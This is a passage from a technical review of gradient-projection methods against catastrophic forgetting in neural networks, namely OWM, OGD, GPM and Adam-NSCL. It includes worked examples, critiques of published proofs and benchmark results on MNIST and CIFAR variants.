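| CIFAR-10, five tasks of two classes | 52.8% | 31.1% | 40.5% (model adaptation) |

Synaptic intelligence, like EWC, penalises changes to important weights. The EWC score on the two groups of digits comes from a larger network, where OWM scored 96.6%.

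OWM may outperform EWC by so much on the two groups of digits partly because the output layer has ten units from the start. In this class-incremental test, the network never sees a 3 and an 8 in the same task. While it learns 0–4, training lowers the output for 8 on images of 3. While it learns 5–9, training lowers the output for 3 on images of 8, and OWM holds all ten outputs steady on images of 3. If this protection is accurate, the network learns to tell the two digits apart. Projection can therefore do better in class-incremental tests than we might expect from a method that never compares old and new classes directly.

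With OWM, a classifier learned 3,755 handwritten Chinese characters one at a time and reached a final accuracy of about 92%, compared with about 96% for people. In the earlier version, which used a simpler classifier, plain sequential training reached 36% and training on all the characters together reached 97%.

This tested only the classifier. A separate network, already trained on the complete training set for the same characters, turned the images into features and stayed fixed while the three-layer classifier learned. When that network was trained on only 500 characters, the classifier learned the other 3,255 with nearly 80% accuracy. This is far above chance, but the drop from 92% shows how much the earlier result depended on pretraining.

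A fixed extractor helps because the classifier's inputs on old images cannot drift, so the induction starts from features that are already useful. It probably also reduces overlap, since an extractor trained to distinguish characters should place them in more distinct directions than raw pixels do. Without a fixed extractor, the early layers must learn features for new images while keeping their responses to old ones, which is hard because images of different objects share many edges and textures.

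The CIFAR-10 experiment was the harder test, because OWM had to train the whole network, including its three convolutional layers, from scratch. It reached 52.8% accuracy, well above the other methods, but still misclassified nearly half the images. OWM also did poorly when Saha and colleagues later tested it on split CIFAR-100. Zeng and colleagues acknowledge that end-to-end training worked less well than training on pretrained features, and they found that accuracy declined as the projector lost rank.

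### The same input with a different question

Some tasks share all their inputs, as when a network learns to classify whether a face is smiling and then whether the same face is attractive. Exact projection would block learning on the second task, because its gradient lies entirely in the space spanned by the first task's inputs.

Zeng and colleagues added a context module to handle this case. It passes the face's features through fixed random weights to 5,000 units, then multiplies each unit's output by a number that depends on the task. A small trainable network computes these numbers from a word vector for the task's name. The classifier therefore receives a different vector for the same face in each task, which leaves OWM free directions for updating the weights. One classifier learned 40 facial attributes in sequence with an average accuracy of about 90%, close to that of 40 classifiers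 trained together. The module needs a signal that identifies the task, so it does not help when a network must infer the task from the image alone.

### Adaptive orthogonal projection

Guo, Hu and colleagues (2022), in *Adaptive Orthogonal Projection for Batch and Online Continual Learning*, identified a problem in OWM's mathematical derivation and proposed adaptive orthogonal projection (AOP) to fix it, also without storing old examples. They report significant gains in accuracy in ordinary training and in online training, where data arrive as a stream. *Defeating Catastrophic Forgetting via Enhanced Orthogonal Weights Modification* (2021) had already proposed another projector to remove what it called an unrealistic assumption in OWM.

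According to *Layerwise Proximal Replay*, AOP incrementally approximates (AAᵀ + αI)⁻¹ with a very low α. This is OWM's projector up to a constant factor, and the low α brings it closer to a strict projection. AOP builds its matrix from batch averages and never refreshes them as the network changes, so the recorded inputs to the deeper layers become outdated. Without stored examples, AOP can't recompute them. AOP scored far below methods that replay old examples in all of the paper's online tests.

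## When does moving at right angles to old gradients preserve old answers?

OWM tries to keep every layer's output fixed on old inputs. This is stricter than necessary, because preserving old answers only requires preserving the network's final output. *Orthogonal Gradient Descent for Continual Learning* (Farajtabar, Azizan and colleagues, 2019) introduces orthogonal gradient descent (OGD), which protects the final output directly. OGD stores the directions in weight space that would change old answers fastest and moves only at right angles to them. This preserves the old answers exactly in a linear model, but in a deep network these directions change as the weights move, so the protection is reliable only near the weights where OGD recorded them.

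### Storing the gradient of an answer

If a network with weights w gives output f(x; w) on input x, a small weight change Δ changes that output by about ∇f·Δ, where ∇f is the gradient of f with respect to the weights. This product is zero when Δ is orthogonal to ∇f. After each task, OGD computes ∇f for a sample of the task's examples and keeps these vectors instead of the data.

A classifier has one output, or logit, for each class. Farajtabar and colleagues store only the gradient of the correct class's logit, which worked slightly better in their tests than storing the gradients of all the logits or the gradient of their average. But the network picks the class with the highest logit, so it can still misclassify an old image if another class's logit rises above the correct class's.

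Stored gradients usually overlap, so subtracting the new gradient's component along each one would remove the shared part more than once. OGD therefore first makes the stored gradients orthogonal with the Gram–Schmidt procedure, which subtracts from each new vector its components along the vectors already in the set. Suppose the output gradients of two old examples are (1, 1, 0) and (1, 0, 1). The procedure keeps the first and replaces the second with (1, 0, 1) − ½(1, 1, 0) = (0.5, −0.5, 1). If the new task's loss gradient is (3, 0, 0), removing its components along these two vectors leaves (1, −1, −1), which is orthogonal to both of the original gradients.

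GEM uses gradients of the loss instead, which carry less information once the network has learned a task. By the chain rule, an example's loss gradient is the sum of its output gradients, each weighted by the derivative of the loss with respect to that output. With the usual classification loss, the weight for each class is its predicted probability minus its target (1 for the correct class and 0 for the others). If the network gives the correct class a probability of 0.99, that class's weight is only −0.01. The loss gradient is then close to zero, although the output gradients may be as large as before.

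As with other projections, a small enough step still lowers the new task's loss. Farajtabar and colleagues prove this for OGD by splitting the loss gradient g into a part p inside the protected subspace and a remainder g̃ orthogonal to it:

g·g̃ = (g̃ + p)·g̃ = ‖g̃‖² + 0

This is positive unless g̃ is zero, but the proof does not say how low the loss will get.

### Old gradients at new weights

The protection can fail in a network with one hidden unit. Suppose the hidden value is h = w₂x₁ + x₂ and the output is w₁h. Task A has the input (1, 0) and the correct answer 1. The network outputs w₁w₂ for this input, so the weights (w₁, w₂) = (1, 1) solve the task. Task B has the input (0, 1) and the correct answer 2, and the network outputs w₁ for this input.

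At (1, 1), OGD stores the gradient of A's output, (w₂, w₁) = (1, 1). Projecting B's loss gradient, (−1, 0), leaves (−0.5, 0.5), so gradient descent moves the weights along (1, −1). When they reach (1 + s, 1 − s), A's output has fallen from 1 to 1 − s², because projection removes only the part of the change proportional to s.

| Stage | Weights | A's output (correct: 1) | B's output (correct: 2) |
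|---|---|---|---|
| Start | (1, 1) | 1 | 1 |
| OGD, a tenth of the way | (1.1, 0.9) | 0.99 | 1.1 |
| OGD, halfway | (1.5, 0.5) | 0.75 | 1.5 |
| OGD, finished | (2, 0) | 0 | 2 |
| Recomputing A's gradient at every tiny step | (2, 0.5) | 1 | 2 |

OGD solves B and completely forgets A, although the weights (2, 0.5) solve both. By the end, the true gradient of A's output is (0, 2), but OGD still keeps its updates orthogonal to the stored gradient, (1, 1). With a smaller learning rate, the weights would end at the same place after more steps. The learning rate would matter if OGD recomputed A's gradient at every step. A's output would then end at about 0.98 with steps of size 0.1, and at 0.68 with steps of size 1. But recomputing the gradient needs A's data, which OGD has discarded. OWM would freeze both weights in this example, which would preserve A's output but make B impossible to learn.

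A low learning rate helps preserve old answers in real networks, probably because training usually ends after a fixed number of passes, before the weights have moved far. Farajtabar and colleagues used a rate of 0.001 and report that OGD sometimes did worse than A-GEM at large rates.

*Local vs Global Continual Learning* (Lanzillotta, Singh and colleagues, 2024) formalizes this condition as the locality assumption. A local method approximates each old task's loss using information from the weights that solved it. The approximation is accurate only in some region around those weights, so the network must stay inside all the old tasks' regions while it learns a new task.

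They then analyse the case where each solution is a minimum of its task's loss and a quadratic approximation of the loss is accurate. If the weights move by Δ from an old task's solution, its loss rises by ½ΔᵀHΔ, where H is the Hessian, the matrix of the loss's second derivatives. They prove that OGD's updates make this term zero, provided the cube of the distance between any two tasks' solutions is small. This works because, when the network fits every old example exactly, H depends only on the output gradients, so the loss has no curvature in directions orthogonal to all of them.

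"Zero" here means zero within the quadratic approximation. In the one-unit network, A's loss along OGD's path is ½s⁴, which has no quadratic term, so the approximation gives zero. The actual loss is 0.00005 at s = 0.1 and 0.5 at s = 1.

To test the role of distance, Lanzillotta and colleagues trained a small network on 20 tasks of rotated digits at several learning rates. Higher rates moved the weights further. Forgetting in the table is the average loss of accuracy on a task since the network learned it, in percentage points:

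| Learning rate | OGD forgetting | OGD accuracy | Replay forgetting | Replay accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 16.1 | 70.4% | 2.6 | 78.9% |
| 0.005 | 24.0 | 70.2% | 5.7 | 85.8% |
| 0.01 | 26.4 | 69.8% | 6.8 | 87.0% |
| 0.1 | 30.0 | 69.1% | 9.1 | 88.6% |

OGD forgot nearly twice as much at the highest learning rate as at the lowest, as the locality assumption predicts. Replay also forgot more at higher rates, even though it does not depend on the old weights, so locality may not explain all of OGD's increase. Replay's overall accuracy still rose with the learning rate because it learned the new tasks better, while OGD's extra forgetting cancelled any such gain. OGD lost 16 points even at the lowest rate, so either the weights had already moved too far or the stored gradients covered too little of the old data.

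### The digit experiments of 2019

Farajtabar and colleagues tested OGD on networks with two hidden layers of 100 units, making five passes through each task's data. They stored 200 gradients per task for OGD and gave A-GEM a memory of the same size for examples. After five permuted MNIST tasks, the final accuracies were:

| Method | Task 1 | Task 2 | Task 3 | Task 4 | Task 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
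| OGD | 79.5% | 88.9% | 89.6% | 91.8% | 92.4% |
| A-GEM | 85.5% | 87.0% | 89.6% | 91.2% | 93.9% |
| EWC | 64.5% | 77.1% | 80.4% | 87.9% | 93.0% |
| Plain training | 60.6% | 77.6% | 79.9% | 87.7% | 92.4% |
| Training on all tasks so far | 93.2% | 91.5% | 91.3% | 91.3% | 88.4% |

OGD kept far more of the first task than plain training did, but less than A-GEM. Outdated gradients should do the most harm on the first task, because training on four more tasks has changed the weights since OGD recorded those gradients. OGD and A-GEM were close on the other four tasks, and across all five OGD averaged 88.4% and A-GEM 89.4%.

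On five tasks with digits rotated by 0 to 40 degrees, OGD averaged 88.3% and A-GEM 87.3%. OGD beat A-GEM most clearly on split MNIST, where each task was to distinguish two digits and had its own output layer. OGD averaged 98.8%, close to the 99.1% from training on all the tasks together, while A-GEM averaged 93.5%, slightly below plain training at 94.3%. These tasks are so easy that the network fits almost every example, which should leave A-GEM's loss gradients close to zero. That would be consistent with the argument for storing output gradients, but the experiment did not isolate this cause.

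All the methods did badly when the tasks differed a lot, for example when the digits turned by more than 90 degrees.

### A guarantee for very wide networks

As a neural network gets wider, each weight has to change less during training. In the limit of infinite width, with suitable scaling, the output behaves as a linear function of the weights:

f(x; w) ≈ f(x; w₀) + ∇f(x; w₀)·(w − w₀)

Here w₀ denotes the initial weights. In this setting, called the neural tangent kernel (NTK) regime, the output gradient is the same at every w, so OGD's stored gradients stay correct as the weights change.

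Bennani, Doan and Sugiyama (2020) prove in *Generalisation Guarantees for Continual Learning with Orthogonal Gradient Descent* that, in this regime, OGD never changes the output on any old training example whose gradient ∇f it has stored. Each later task changes that output by the dot product of ∇f with the task's total weight change. Every step is orthogonal to ∇f, so this dot product is zero no matter how far the weights move or how many tasks follow.

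The theorem assumes that the network's outputs are linear in its weights and that a gradient is stored for every example to be protected. Protecting all the training data would therefore require unlimited memory. Neither condition holds in practice. A real network's output gradients change during training, and OGD stores only a sample of gradients because each one has as many entries as the network has weights. The theorem also does not establish whether the network learns the new task.

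To extend the result to unseen data, Bennani and colleagues derive upper bounds on the expected loss on each task. The bound for plain training has an extra term for forgetting, so they conclude that OGD's bound is tighter. That doesn't strictly follow, because projection leaves the network less freedom to fit new data, which can make the other terms larger. Their derivation of the forgetting term also replaces the squared length of a sum of vectors with the sum of their squared lengths, which can be too small when the vectors point in similar directions. Neither problem affects the theorem about stored examples.

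The experiments partly support the theory. OGD's training accuracy on the stored examples from the first task changed less as the hidden layers got wider. Bennani and colleagues also tested a variant called OGD+, which keeps some old examples and recomputes their output gradients after every task. OGD+ loses OGD's advantage of not storing data, but it shows how much outdated gradients matter. The table gives average forgetting in percentage points. For CUB-200, a set of bird photographs, they trained only a small classifier on top of a fixed, pretrained network.

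| Benchmark | Weights per example in a task | OGD | OGD+ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Permuted MNIST, 15 tasks | 2 | 9.7 | 6.0 |
| Rotated MNIST, 15 tasks | 2 | 17.8 | 8.6 |
| Split CIFAR-100, 20 tasks | 28 | 20.9 | 21.6 |
| CUB-200, 10 tasks | 1,166 | 13.0 | 12.9 |

Recomputing the gradients cut forgetting by more than a third on permuted digits and by half on rotated ones, but made no clear difference on the other two benchmarks. Bennani and colleagues' explanation is that output gradients barely change in networks with so many weights per example. But if the gradients barely changed, the theorem would predict little forgetting on the stored examples, so most of the 21 and 13 points of forgetting on these benchmarks would have to come from images that OGD did not store. The gradients may instead have changed so much within each task that updating them between tasks was too late.

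In further tests, A-GEM outperformed OGD and OGD+ on most benchmarks, even though it protects only one direction at a time. Bennani and colleagues think this is probably because A-GEM recomputes its gradient at every step.

*The Importance of Being Lazy* (2025) reports that making a network wider helps only when it reduces feature learning, the change in the network's internal representations during training. Networks performed best at a critical level of feature learning that depended on how much the tasks changed. A network that stays close to linear is easier to protect from forgetting, but it may lose some of the learning that makes deep networks useful.

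### A guarantee for linear regression

OGD can also learn the new task perfectly in some cases. Peng, Giampouras and Vidal (2023), in *The Ideal Continual Learner*, study linear regression, where each task has a matrix of inputs X and a vector of correct answers y, and its loss is ‖Xw − y‖². The output gradients are just the inputs, so OGD restricts updates to the directions that leave the outputs on all old inputs unchanged. If K is a matrix whose orthonormal columns span those directions, a step with learning rate γ and loss gradient g is:

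w ← w − γKKᵀg

This is ordinary gradient descent on the new loss, with the weights confined to w̃ + Ka, where w̃ is the weights after the previous task and a can be any vector. If w̃ solves all the old tasks, so does every point in this set. Peng and colleagues prove that OGD then converges to the point in the set with the lowest new loss. If some weights solve all the tasks, old and new, that loss is also the lowest possible for the new task. In that case, OGD solves every task after training on each one only once. Evron and colleagues showed that plain training may need to revisit the tasks many times.

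This stronger conclusion needs more assumptions:

- The output must be linear in the weights, and the loss must be the squared error.
- OGD must protect all the old inputs.
- Each task must train to convergence with suitable learning rates.
- At least one set of weights must solve all the tasks.

Deep networks violate the first condition, and practical versions of OGD violate the second. The third fails for ordinary classifiers because a network that already classifies every training example correctly can usually keep lowering the standard classification loss by making its outputs larger. Peng and colleagues show that if OGD solves the earlier tasks only approximately, it still performs gradient descent within w̃ + Ka, but the errors on those tasks remain.

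Large networks may satisfy the last condition, since they can often fit all the tasks when trained on them together. When the condition fails, OGD can learn nothing of the new task. This happens in the two-weight model if B has the input (2, 2) and the correct answer 3. Bennani and colleagues' theorem still holds in that case, because A's output does not change.

### Natural gradients and the wrong right angle

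Two weight changes of equal length can affect a network's predictions very differently. The Fisher information matrix F measures how strongly small weight changes alter the predicted probabilities. Natural gradient descent corrects for these differences by multiplying the gradient g by F⁻¹, which makes the steps larger in directions that barely affect the predictions and smaller in sensitive ones.

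Yadav, Mendoza and Korrapati (2025), in *ONG*, combined this with OGD. Orthogonal natural gradient descent (ONG) multiplies both the new gradient and the stored output gradients by an approximation of F⁻¹, then projects in the ordinary way. After 15 tasks, it had forgotten far more than OGD:

| Method | Permuted: accuracy | Permuted: forgetting | Rotated: accuracy | Rotated: forgetting |
|---|---|---|---|---|
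| OGD | 82.7% | 4.2 points | 77.7% | 16.1 points |
| ONG | 32.5% | 58.7 points | 69.1% | 28.7 points |

ONG did learn new tasks well, scoring 96.4% on the last permuted task to OGD's 93.4%. Yadav and colleagues suggest that natural gradients and ordinary projection use incompatible geometries, and a small example supports this. Suppose an old output has the gradient (1, 1), and F is diagonal with entries 1 and 4. ONG stores F⁻¹(1, 1) = (1, 0.25). The step (1, −4) is orthogonal to this vector, but it changes the old output by 1 − 4 = −3. ONG therefore fails to protect old answers even to first order, whereas OGD would have required a step along (1, −1), which is orthogonal to the old gradient itself.

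Their proof that ONG's step lowers the loss has a similar flaw. It shows that the projected step has a non-negative dot product with the natural gradient, but whether the loss falls depends on the dot product with the ordinary gradient. With the same F, suppose g = (2, 4) and the stored vector is (1, 1). The natural gradient is (2, 1), and projection leaves (0.5, −0.5). The dot product of this projected step with g is −1, so subtracting the step raises the loss.

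Garg, Kolhe and colleagues (2026), in *Fisher-Orthogonal Projected Natural Gradient Descent for Continual Learning*, instead use the Fisher matrix to define right angles. Their method, FOPNG, clearly outperformed OGD on rotated digits, split MNIST, split CIFAR-10 and split CIFAR-100, though EWC also did very well on CIFAR-100. FOPNG did poorly on permuted digits and took 40% to 80% longer to run than OGD or EWC.

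It is unclear how much of the improvement comes from the new definition of a right angle, because the published formula is not an exact projection. If the Fisher matrices for the old and new tasks both equal c times the identity, the formula removes c times the gradient's component along the stored directions. This is an exact projection only when c is 1.

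## How does GPM decide which directions to protect?

Saha and colleagues' gradient projection memory (GPM) protects the directions of each layer's inputs, as OWM does. After each task, it finds the smallest set of directions that captures a chosen share (the threshold) of the energy in those inputs, and stores only these directions. OGD instead stores gradients, which have an entry for every weight and become outdated as the weights move.

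### From activations to stored directions

GPM trains on the first task without any constraint. It then passes a random sample of the task's training examples through the network (125 images in the CIFAR-100 experiments) and records the input that each layer receives. For a given layer, these inputs form the columns of a matrix R. GPM applies SVD to R and keeps the top k directions, where k is the smallest number that satisfies:

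‖Rₖ‖² ≥ ε‖R‖²

Here ‖R‖² is the total energy of the inputs, Rₖ is R rebuilt from only its top k directions, and ε is the threshold. These k directions become the columns of M and span the protected subspace, which Saha and colleagues call the core gradient space.

Suppose a layer's input vectors have three entries, and the sampled vectors have singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1 along the three axes. The energies (squared singular values) are 100, 1 and 0.01, so the first direction holds 99.0% of the total and the first two hold 99.99%. With a threshold of 0.95, GPM protects only (1, 0, 0). With a threshold of 0.995, it also protects (0, 1, 0).

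While the network learns the second task, GPM projects the gradient G of each dense layer (one that connects every input to every output):

G ← G − GMMᵀ

With the threshold at 0.95, a row (2, 3, 1) of the gradient becomes (0, 3, 1).

After the second task, GPM builds a new R from that task's examples alone. Some of their energy usually lies along directions that are already in M, so GPM removes this part first:

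R̂ = R − MMᵀR

It then applies SVD to R̂ and appends the fewest new directions that satisfy:

‖MMᵀR‖² + ‖R̂ₖ‖² ≥ ε‖R‖²

The first term is the energy that the stored directions already capture. Suppose the second task's sample is (3, 4, 0) and (3, 0, 1), with a total energy of 35. The stored direction, (1, 0, 0), captures 18, or 51%. The remainders are (0, 4, 0) and (0, 0, 1), with energies of 16 and 1. Adding (0, 1, 0) brings the captured share to 34/35, or 97%, which meets a threshold of 0.95. M now has two columns, and one direction is still free for the third task. If the stored direction alone had captured 95% of the energy, GPM would not have added a new one.

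The new directions come from R̂, so they are orthogonal to the old ones and the projection formula stays valid. GPM repeats these steps after every task and never removes a stored direction. It blocks each direction either completely or not at all, whereas OWM lets through a fraction of the gradient that depends on the direction's energy.

### How image patches become input vectors

A convolutional layer slides small filters across an image. At each position, a filter multiplies the patch beneath it by its weights, entry by entry, and adds the results. This is a dot product, so each patch acts as an input vector.

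The first layer of the CIFAR-100 network has 64 filters, each covering a patch of 4 × 4 pixels in three colour channels, or 48 numbers. A filter fits in 29 × 29 = 841 positions in a 32 × 32 pixel image. The patches form the rows of an 841 × 48 matrix X, and the filters form the columns of a 48 × 64 matrix W. The layer's output is the matrix product XW.

If Δ is the matrix of errors at the output, the gradient is XᵀΔ. Each of its columns belongs to one filter and is a weighted sum of patches. The filters are columns here, while a dense layer's weight vectors are rows, so the projection goes on the other side:

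G ← G − MMᵀG

If the columns of M span all the old patches, the projected update leaves the output unchanged at every position, for the same reason as in a dense layer. GPM builds R for a convolutional layer by using the patches from all the sampled images as columns.

The filter size and the number of channels therefore fix the number of directions, however large the image is. The table shows how many directions GPM stored in one run on ten CIFAR-100 tasks:

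| Layer | Available | Task 1 | Added by task 2 | Added by task 3 | Stored after task 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Convolutional 1 | 48 | 7 | 3 | 0 | 22 |
| Convolutional 2 | 576 | 125 | 44 | 20 | 417 |
| Convolutional 3 | 512 | 197 | 74 | 29 | 473 |
| Dense 1 | 1,024 | 80 | 81 | 71 | 769 |
| Dense 2 | 2,048 | 98 | 101 | 93 | 1,012 |

In the convolutional layers, the second and third tasks added far fewer directions than the first, probably because photographs of different objects contain similar edges and textures. In the dense layers, each later task added about as many directions as the first.

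The number of directions GPM protects in the dense layers also depends on the sample. Each image gives a dense layer only one input vector, so 125 images can supply at most 125 directions. The last dense layer needed 98 of them for the first task, so a different sample would probably have produced a noticeably different subspace. Meeting the threshold on the sample doesn't guarantee meeting it on the task's other 4,625 training images, although GPM's very low forgetting in this experiment suggests that the sample was good enough.

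### Interference in the unprotected directions

A later task can still change old outputs through the directions that GPM leaves free. If ΔW is the total change in a dense layer's weights and uᵢ is the direction with singular value σᵢ, the squared changes in the layer's outputs on the sampled inputs add up to:

σ₁²‖ΔWu₁‖² + σ₂²‖ΔWu₂‖² + …

Projection sets the terms for the protected directions to zero. In the example with singular values of 10, 1 and 0.1, a weight change of length 1 contributes 100 along the first direction, 1 along the second and 0.01 along the third. With a threshold of 0.95, GPM blocks only the first direction, where a change does the most damage. A change of length 10 along the second would still do as much damage as an unblocked change of length 1 along the first.

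Pham, Vepakomma and Horváth (2026), in *Learning in the Null Space*, use this to show that the layer's output for each old input changes by at most the largest unprotected singular value times the size of the weight change. They suggest limiting that size with weight decay, which pulls the trained values towards zero. On split CIFAR-100, adding weight decay to their own method moved backward transfer from −0.28 to +0.03 points, a difference within the variation between runs.

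The threshold also applies to the inputs as a group, so GPM can leave a rare kind of input unprotected. Suppose 99 sampled inputs are (1, 0) and one is (0, 1). The first direction holds 99% of the energy, so with a threshold of 0.95 GPM protects only that direction, and the input (0, 1) gets no protection.

Saha and colleagues measured the leftover interference on split CIFAR-100 by multiplying the weight changes since task 1 by task 1's inputs. As they raised the threshold, these products clustered more tightly around zero, forgetting fell, and average accuracy rose.

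GPM's experiments used thresholds between 0.95 and 1, chosen separately for each benchmark. On CIFAR-100, the threshold started at 0.97 and rose by 0.003 with each task. On permuted MNIST, it was 0.95 in the first layer and 0.99 in the others. The first layer held 87% of the weights, and the lower threshold left more directions there free for new tasks. Such thresholds are easier to choose when all the tasks are known in advance than when they arrive one at a time.

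A small leftover change may do more harm than its size suggests. In *On the Implicit Adversariality of Catastrophic Forgetting in Deep Continual Learning*, Peng, Zhang and colleagues (2025) trained networks on two tasks without protection. Nearly 10% of the squared length of the second task's weight change lay along the 0.06% of directions in which the first task's loss curved most sharply. They attribute this to the fact that training tends to produce weight matrices dominated by a few directions. Inputs pass forward through these matrices and errors pass backward, which pushes the new gradients and the old task's sensitive directions into the same small subspace.

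GPM reduces this alignment only on the forward side. Its projection restricts which inputs a weight change responds to, but not which of the layer's outputs the change affects. Peng, Zhang and colleagues added a similar projection on the backward side and report that it improved the prevention of forgetting by 8.1% and final performance by 5.9% over existing projection methods. Duncker and colleagues' recurrent networks also forgot less with projection on both sides.

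### The experiments of 2021

Saha and colleagues tested GPM on ten permuted MNIST tasks, ten CIFAR-100 tasks and 20 miniImageNet tasks. They also used a sequence of five different datasets, including house numbers, clothing and letters. They ran every method themselves and averaged five runs. The strongest competitor was usually HAT (hard attention to the task), which learns a mask over the network's units for each task. The table gives average accuracy in percent, with backward transfer in brackets:

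| Method | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 | Split miniImageNet | Five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM | 93.91 (−0.03) | 72.48 (0.00) | 60.41 (0.00) | 91.22 (−0.01) |
| HAT | – | 72.06 (0.00) | 59.78 (−0.03) | 91.32 (−0.01) |
| EWC | 89.97 (−0.04) | 68.80 (−0.02) | 52.01 (−0.12) | 88.64 (−0.04) |
| Replay | 87.24 (−0.11) | 71.73 (−0.06) | 58.94 (−0.07) | 88.31 (−0.04) |
| A-GEM | 83.56 (−0.14) | 63.98 (−0.15) | 57.24 (−0.12) | 84.04 (−0.12) |
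| OWM | 90.71 (−0.01) | 50.94 (−0.30) | – | – |
| OGD | 82.56 (−0.14) | – | – | – |
| All tasks together | 96.70 | 79.58 | 69.46 | 91.54 |

GPM almost eliminated forgetting on the three photograph benchmarks, but its accuracy was about the same as HAT's. On CIFAR-100 they differed by 0.42 points, with standard deviations of 0.40 for GPM and 0.50 for HAT. When Pham and colleagues reran GPM with five random seeds, it scored 71.63%, slightly below HAT's published figure, with backward transfer of −0.28 points. Their rerun on miniImageNet scored 63.56%, three points above the original, but with a standard deviation of 2.42. Saha and colleagues' public code doesn't include the miniImageNet experiment, which may have made it harder to repeat exactly.

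GPM still scored seven points below joint training on CIFAR-100 and nine below it on miniImageNet. It forgot almost nothing, so most of this gap must come from learning the later tasks less well than joint training did. Relaxed versions of GPM are designed to address this problem.

On Permuted MNIST, making five passes through each task's data instead of one raised GPM's accuracy from 91.7% to 93.9%, but lowered OGD's from 85.2% to 82.6% and GEM's from 88.7% to 83.4%. OGD and GEM rely on gradients of old examples, and OGD's protection weakens as the weights move further from their old values. GPM's protection depends on each layer's inputs from old tasks, so it does not weaken in this way, at least while the earlier layers keep those inputs nearly fixed.

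OWM's low score on CIFAR-100 is not an inherent limit of the method, though Saha and colleagues took it as a sign that OWM scales poorly to convolutional networks. In *Training Networks in Null Space of Feature Covariance for Continual Learning*, Wang, Li and colleagues (2021) also split CIFAR-100 into ten tasks, but used ResNet-18, a deeper convolutional network than the five-layer one Saha and colleagues used. OWM scored 68.89%, with a backward transfer of only −1.88 points. The lower score may reflect the network or the choice of settings. Wang and colleagues report that OWM's constant α was hard to tune for each layer.

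In another test, each of 20 tasks contained five related CIFAR-100 classes. GPM scored 57.72% with a fixed-size network. APD, the best of the methods that add weights as tasks arrive, scored 56.81% with a network 30% larger, and 20 separate networks scored 61.00%. The figures for the other methods came from the paper that introduced APD.

### Memory and training time

On permuted digits, GPM used about 400 times less memory than OGD. For each of ten tasks, OGD stored 200 gradients of roughly 89,000 entries each. GPM's vectors had at most 784 entries, one for each pixel, and a layer cannot have more directions than its input has entries.

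The comparison with replay favored GPM on memory. Saha and colleagues let replay store about as many numbers as GPM could ever need, which came to 2,000 images for CIFAR-100. But a pixel value fits in one byte, while an entry in a direction vector usually takes four, so replay could have kept several times as many images in the same number of bytes.

GPM was also fast. It computes MMᵀ once at the start of each task, so each training step needs only one extra matrix multiplication per layer. The table gives total training times in seconds:

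| Method | Permuted MNIST | Split CIFAR-100 | Split miniImageNet | Five datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPM | 245 | 770 | 3,387 | 5,008 |
| Replay | 259 | 1,147 | 2,775 | 7,015 |
| HAT | – | 1,248 | 3,077 | 7,246 |
| EWC | 645 | 1,352 | 4,138 | 7,613 |
| A-GEM | 445 | 2,678 | 6,069 | 12,077 |
| OWM | 396 | 1,856 | – | – |

Updating the stored directions, including the SVD, took 3% of GPM's time on CIFAR-100 but 30% on miniImageNet, where the network made only ten passes through each task's data. On CIFAR-100 and the five datasets, training on a task stopped once the validation loss no longer improved, so the times there depend on both how soon each method stopped and how long each step took.

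### Conditions that helped GPM

Several choices in these experiments made old answers easier to protect:

- On every benchmark except permuted MNIST, each task had its own output layer, which GPM trained without any constraint. The network also received the task's identity at test time.
- The networks had no biases.
- Batch normalisation rescales a layer's activations with a learned scale and shift. The network learned these parameters on the first task and kept them for all the others.
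- Training used plain stochastic gradient descent, which subtracts a multiple of the projected gradient and nothing else.

The choice of optimiser matters because many optimisers would undo the projection. Adam divides each weight's step by a running estimate of how large that weight's gradients have been. Suppose the protected direction is (1, 1) and the projected gradient is (−1, 1). If Adam doubles the second entry relative to the first, the step becomes (−1, 2), which has a component along (1, 1). Pham and colleagues avoid this by writing the weight change as a product of two matrices. The first contains the weak directions and stays fixed while the optimiser changes the second, so every update stays in the allowed subspace.

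The separate output layers also matter, because choosing the right one requires knowing which task an input belongs to, and in use this is often unknown. For this reason, *LibContinual* (Li, Liu and colleagues, 2025), a software library for comparing continual-learning methods, concentrates on class-incremental tests. Saha and colleagues ran one such test, in which the network learned the ten digits one at a time and then had to choose among all of them. GPM scored 70.67%, with a backward transfer of −0.26. In results taken from an earlier paper, two methods that replay generated images scored 59.60% and 81.80%, and EWC scored 10.00%, no better than guessing.

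GPM did better than one form of replay but forgot far more than in the task-incremental tests. Saha and colleagues concluded that the best results in this setting would require some replay of old data, and they proposed combining replay with GPM.

### Adam-NSCL and the covariance of old inputs

Wang and colleagues published a similar method, Adam-NSCL, in the same year. It summarises each layer's old inputs in their uncentred covariance matrix C, which is the average of xxᵀ over those inputs x. If v is a direction of length 1, vᵀCv is the average squared component of the inputs along v. This is zero only when no old input has a component along v, so C has the same null space as the inputs.

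The covariance is easy to update. After a task with n new examples, following N earlier ones, Adam-NSCL computes the new task's covariance and takes a weighted average:

C ← [N / (N + n)] C + [n / (N + n)] C_new

Adam-NSCL's matrix C is the same size as OWM's projector, and neither grows as tasks are added. GPM stores fewer numbers until its protected subspace fills the layer's input space, but it uses only a sample of each task's examples, while Adam-NSCL uses all of them.

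SVD of C gives the same kind of directions as in GPM, with singular values λ that measure average energy. Adam-NSCL treats a direction as part of the approximate null space if:

λ ≤ aλ_min

Here λ_min is the smallest singular value and a is a hyperparameter, usually 10 or 30. If three directions have energies in the ratio 100 to 1 to 0.01, setting a = 10 leaves only the third direction free. The second becomes free only when a reaches 100.

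A cut-off based on the smallest singular value always leaves at least one direction free, but it can also remove protection from a direction that was protected earlier. Suppose task 1 has average energies of 1 and 0.01 along two directions. With a set to 10, Adam-NSCL leaves free any direction whose energy is within ten times the smallest, so it protects only the first. Task 2 has the same number of examples, with energies of 0 and 1, so the averages become 0.5 and 0.505. Both are now within ten times the smallest, and task 3 may change the weights in either direction. GPM would have protected both directions, leaving none in which task 3 could change the weights.

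Real layers have hundreds or thousands of directions, and some of them usually have very little energy. Wang and colleagues found that the directions they left free held at most about 1.3% of the energy in the four layers they plotted for CIFAR-100. This is comparable to using a GPM threshold of about 0.987.

Adam-NSCL also changes the order of the steps. It lets Adam compute its update first and then projects the result:

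Δw = U₂U₂ᵀg

The columns of U₂ are the free directions, and g is Adam's proposed update. The actual change in the weights therefore stays in the approximate null space. The proof that this step lowers the new task's loss treats g as the gradient of the loss, which is the same gap as in the proof for ONG. In practice, Wang and colleagues found that training did lower the loss on each new task.

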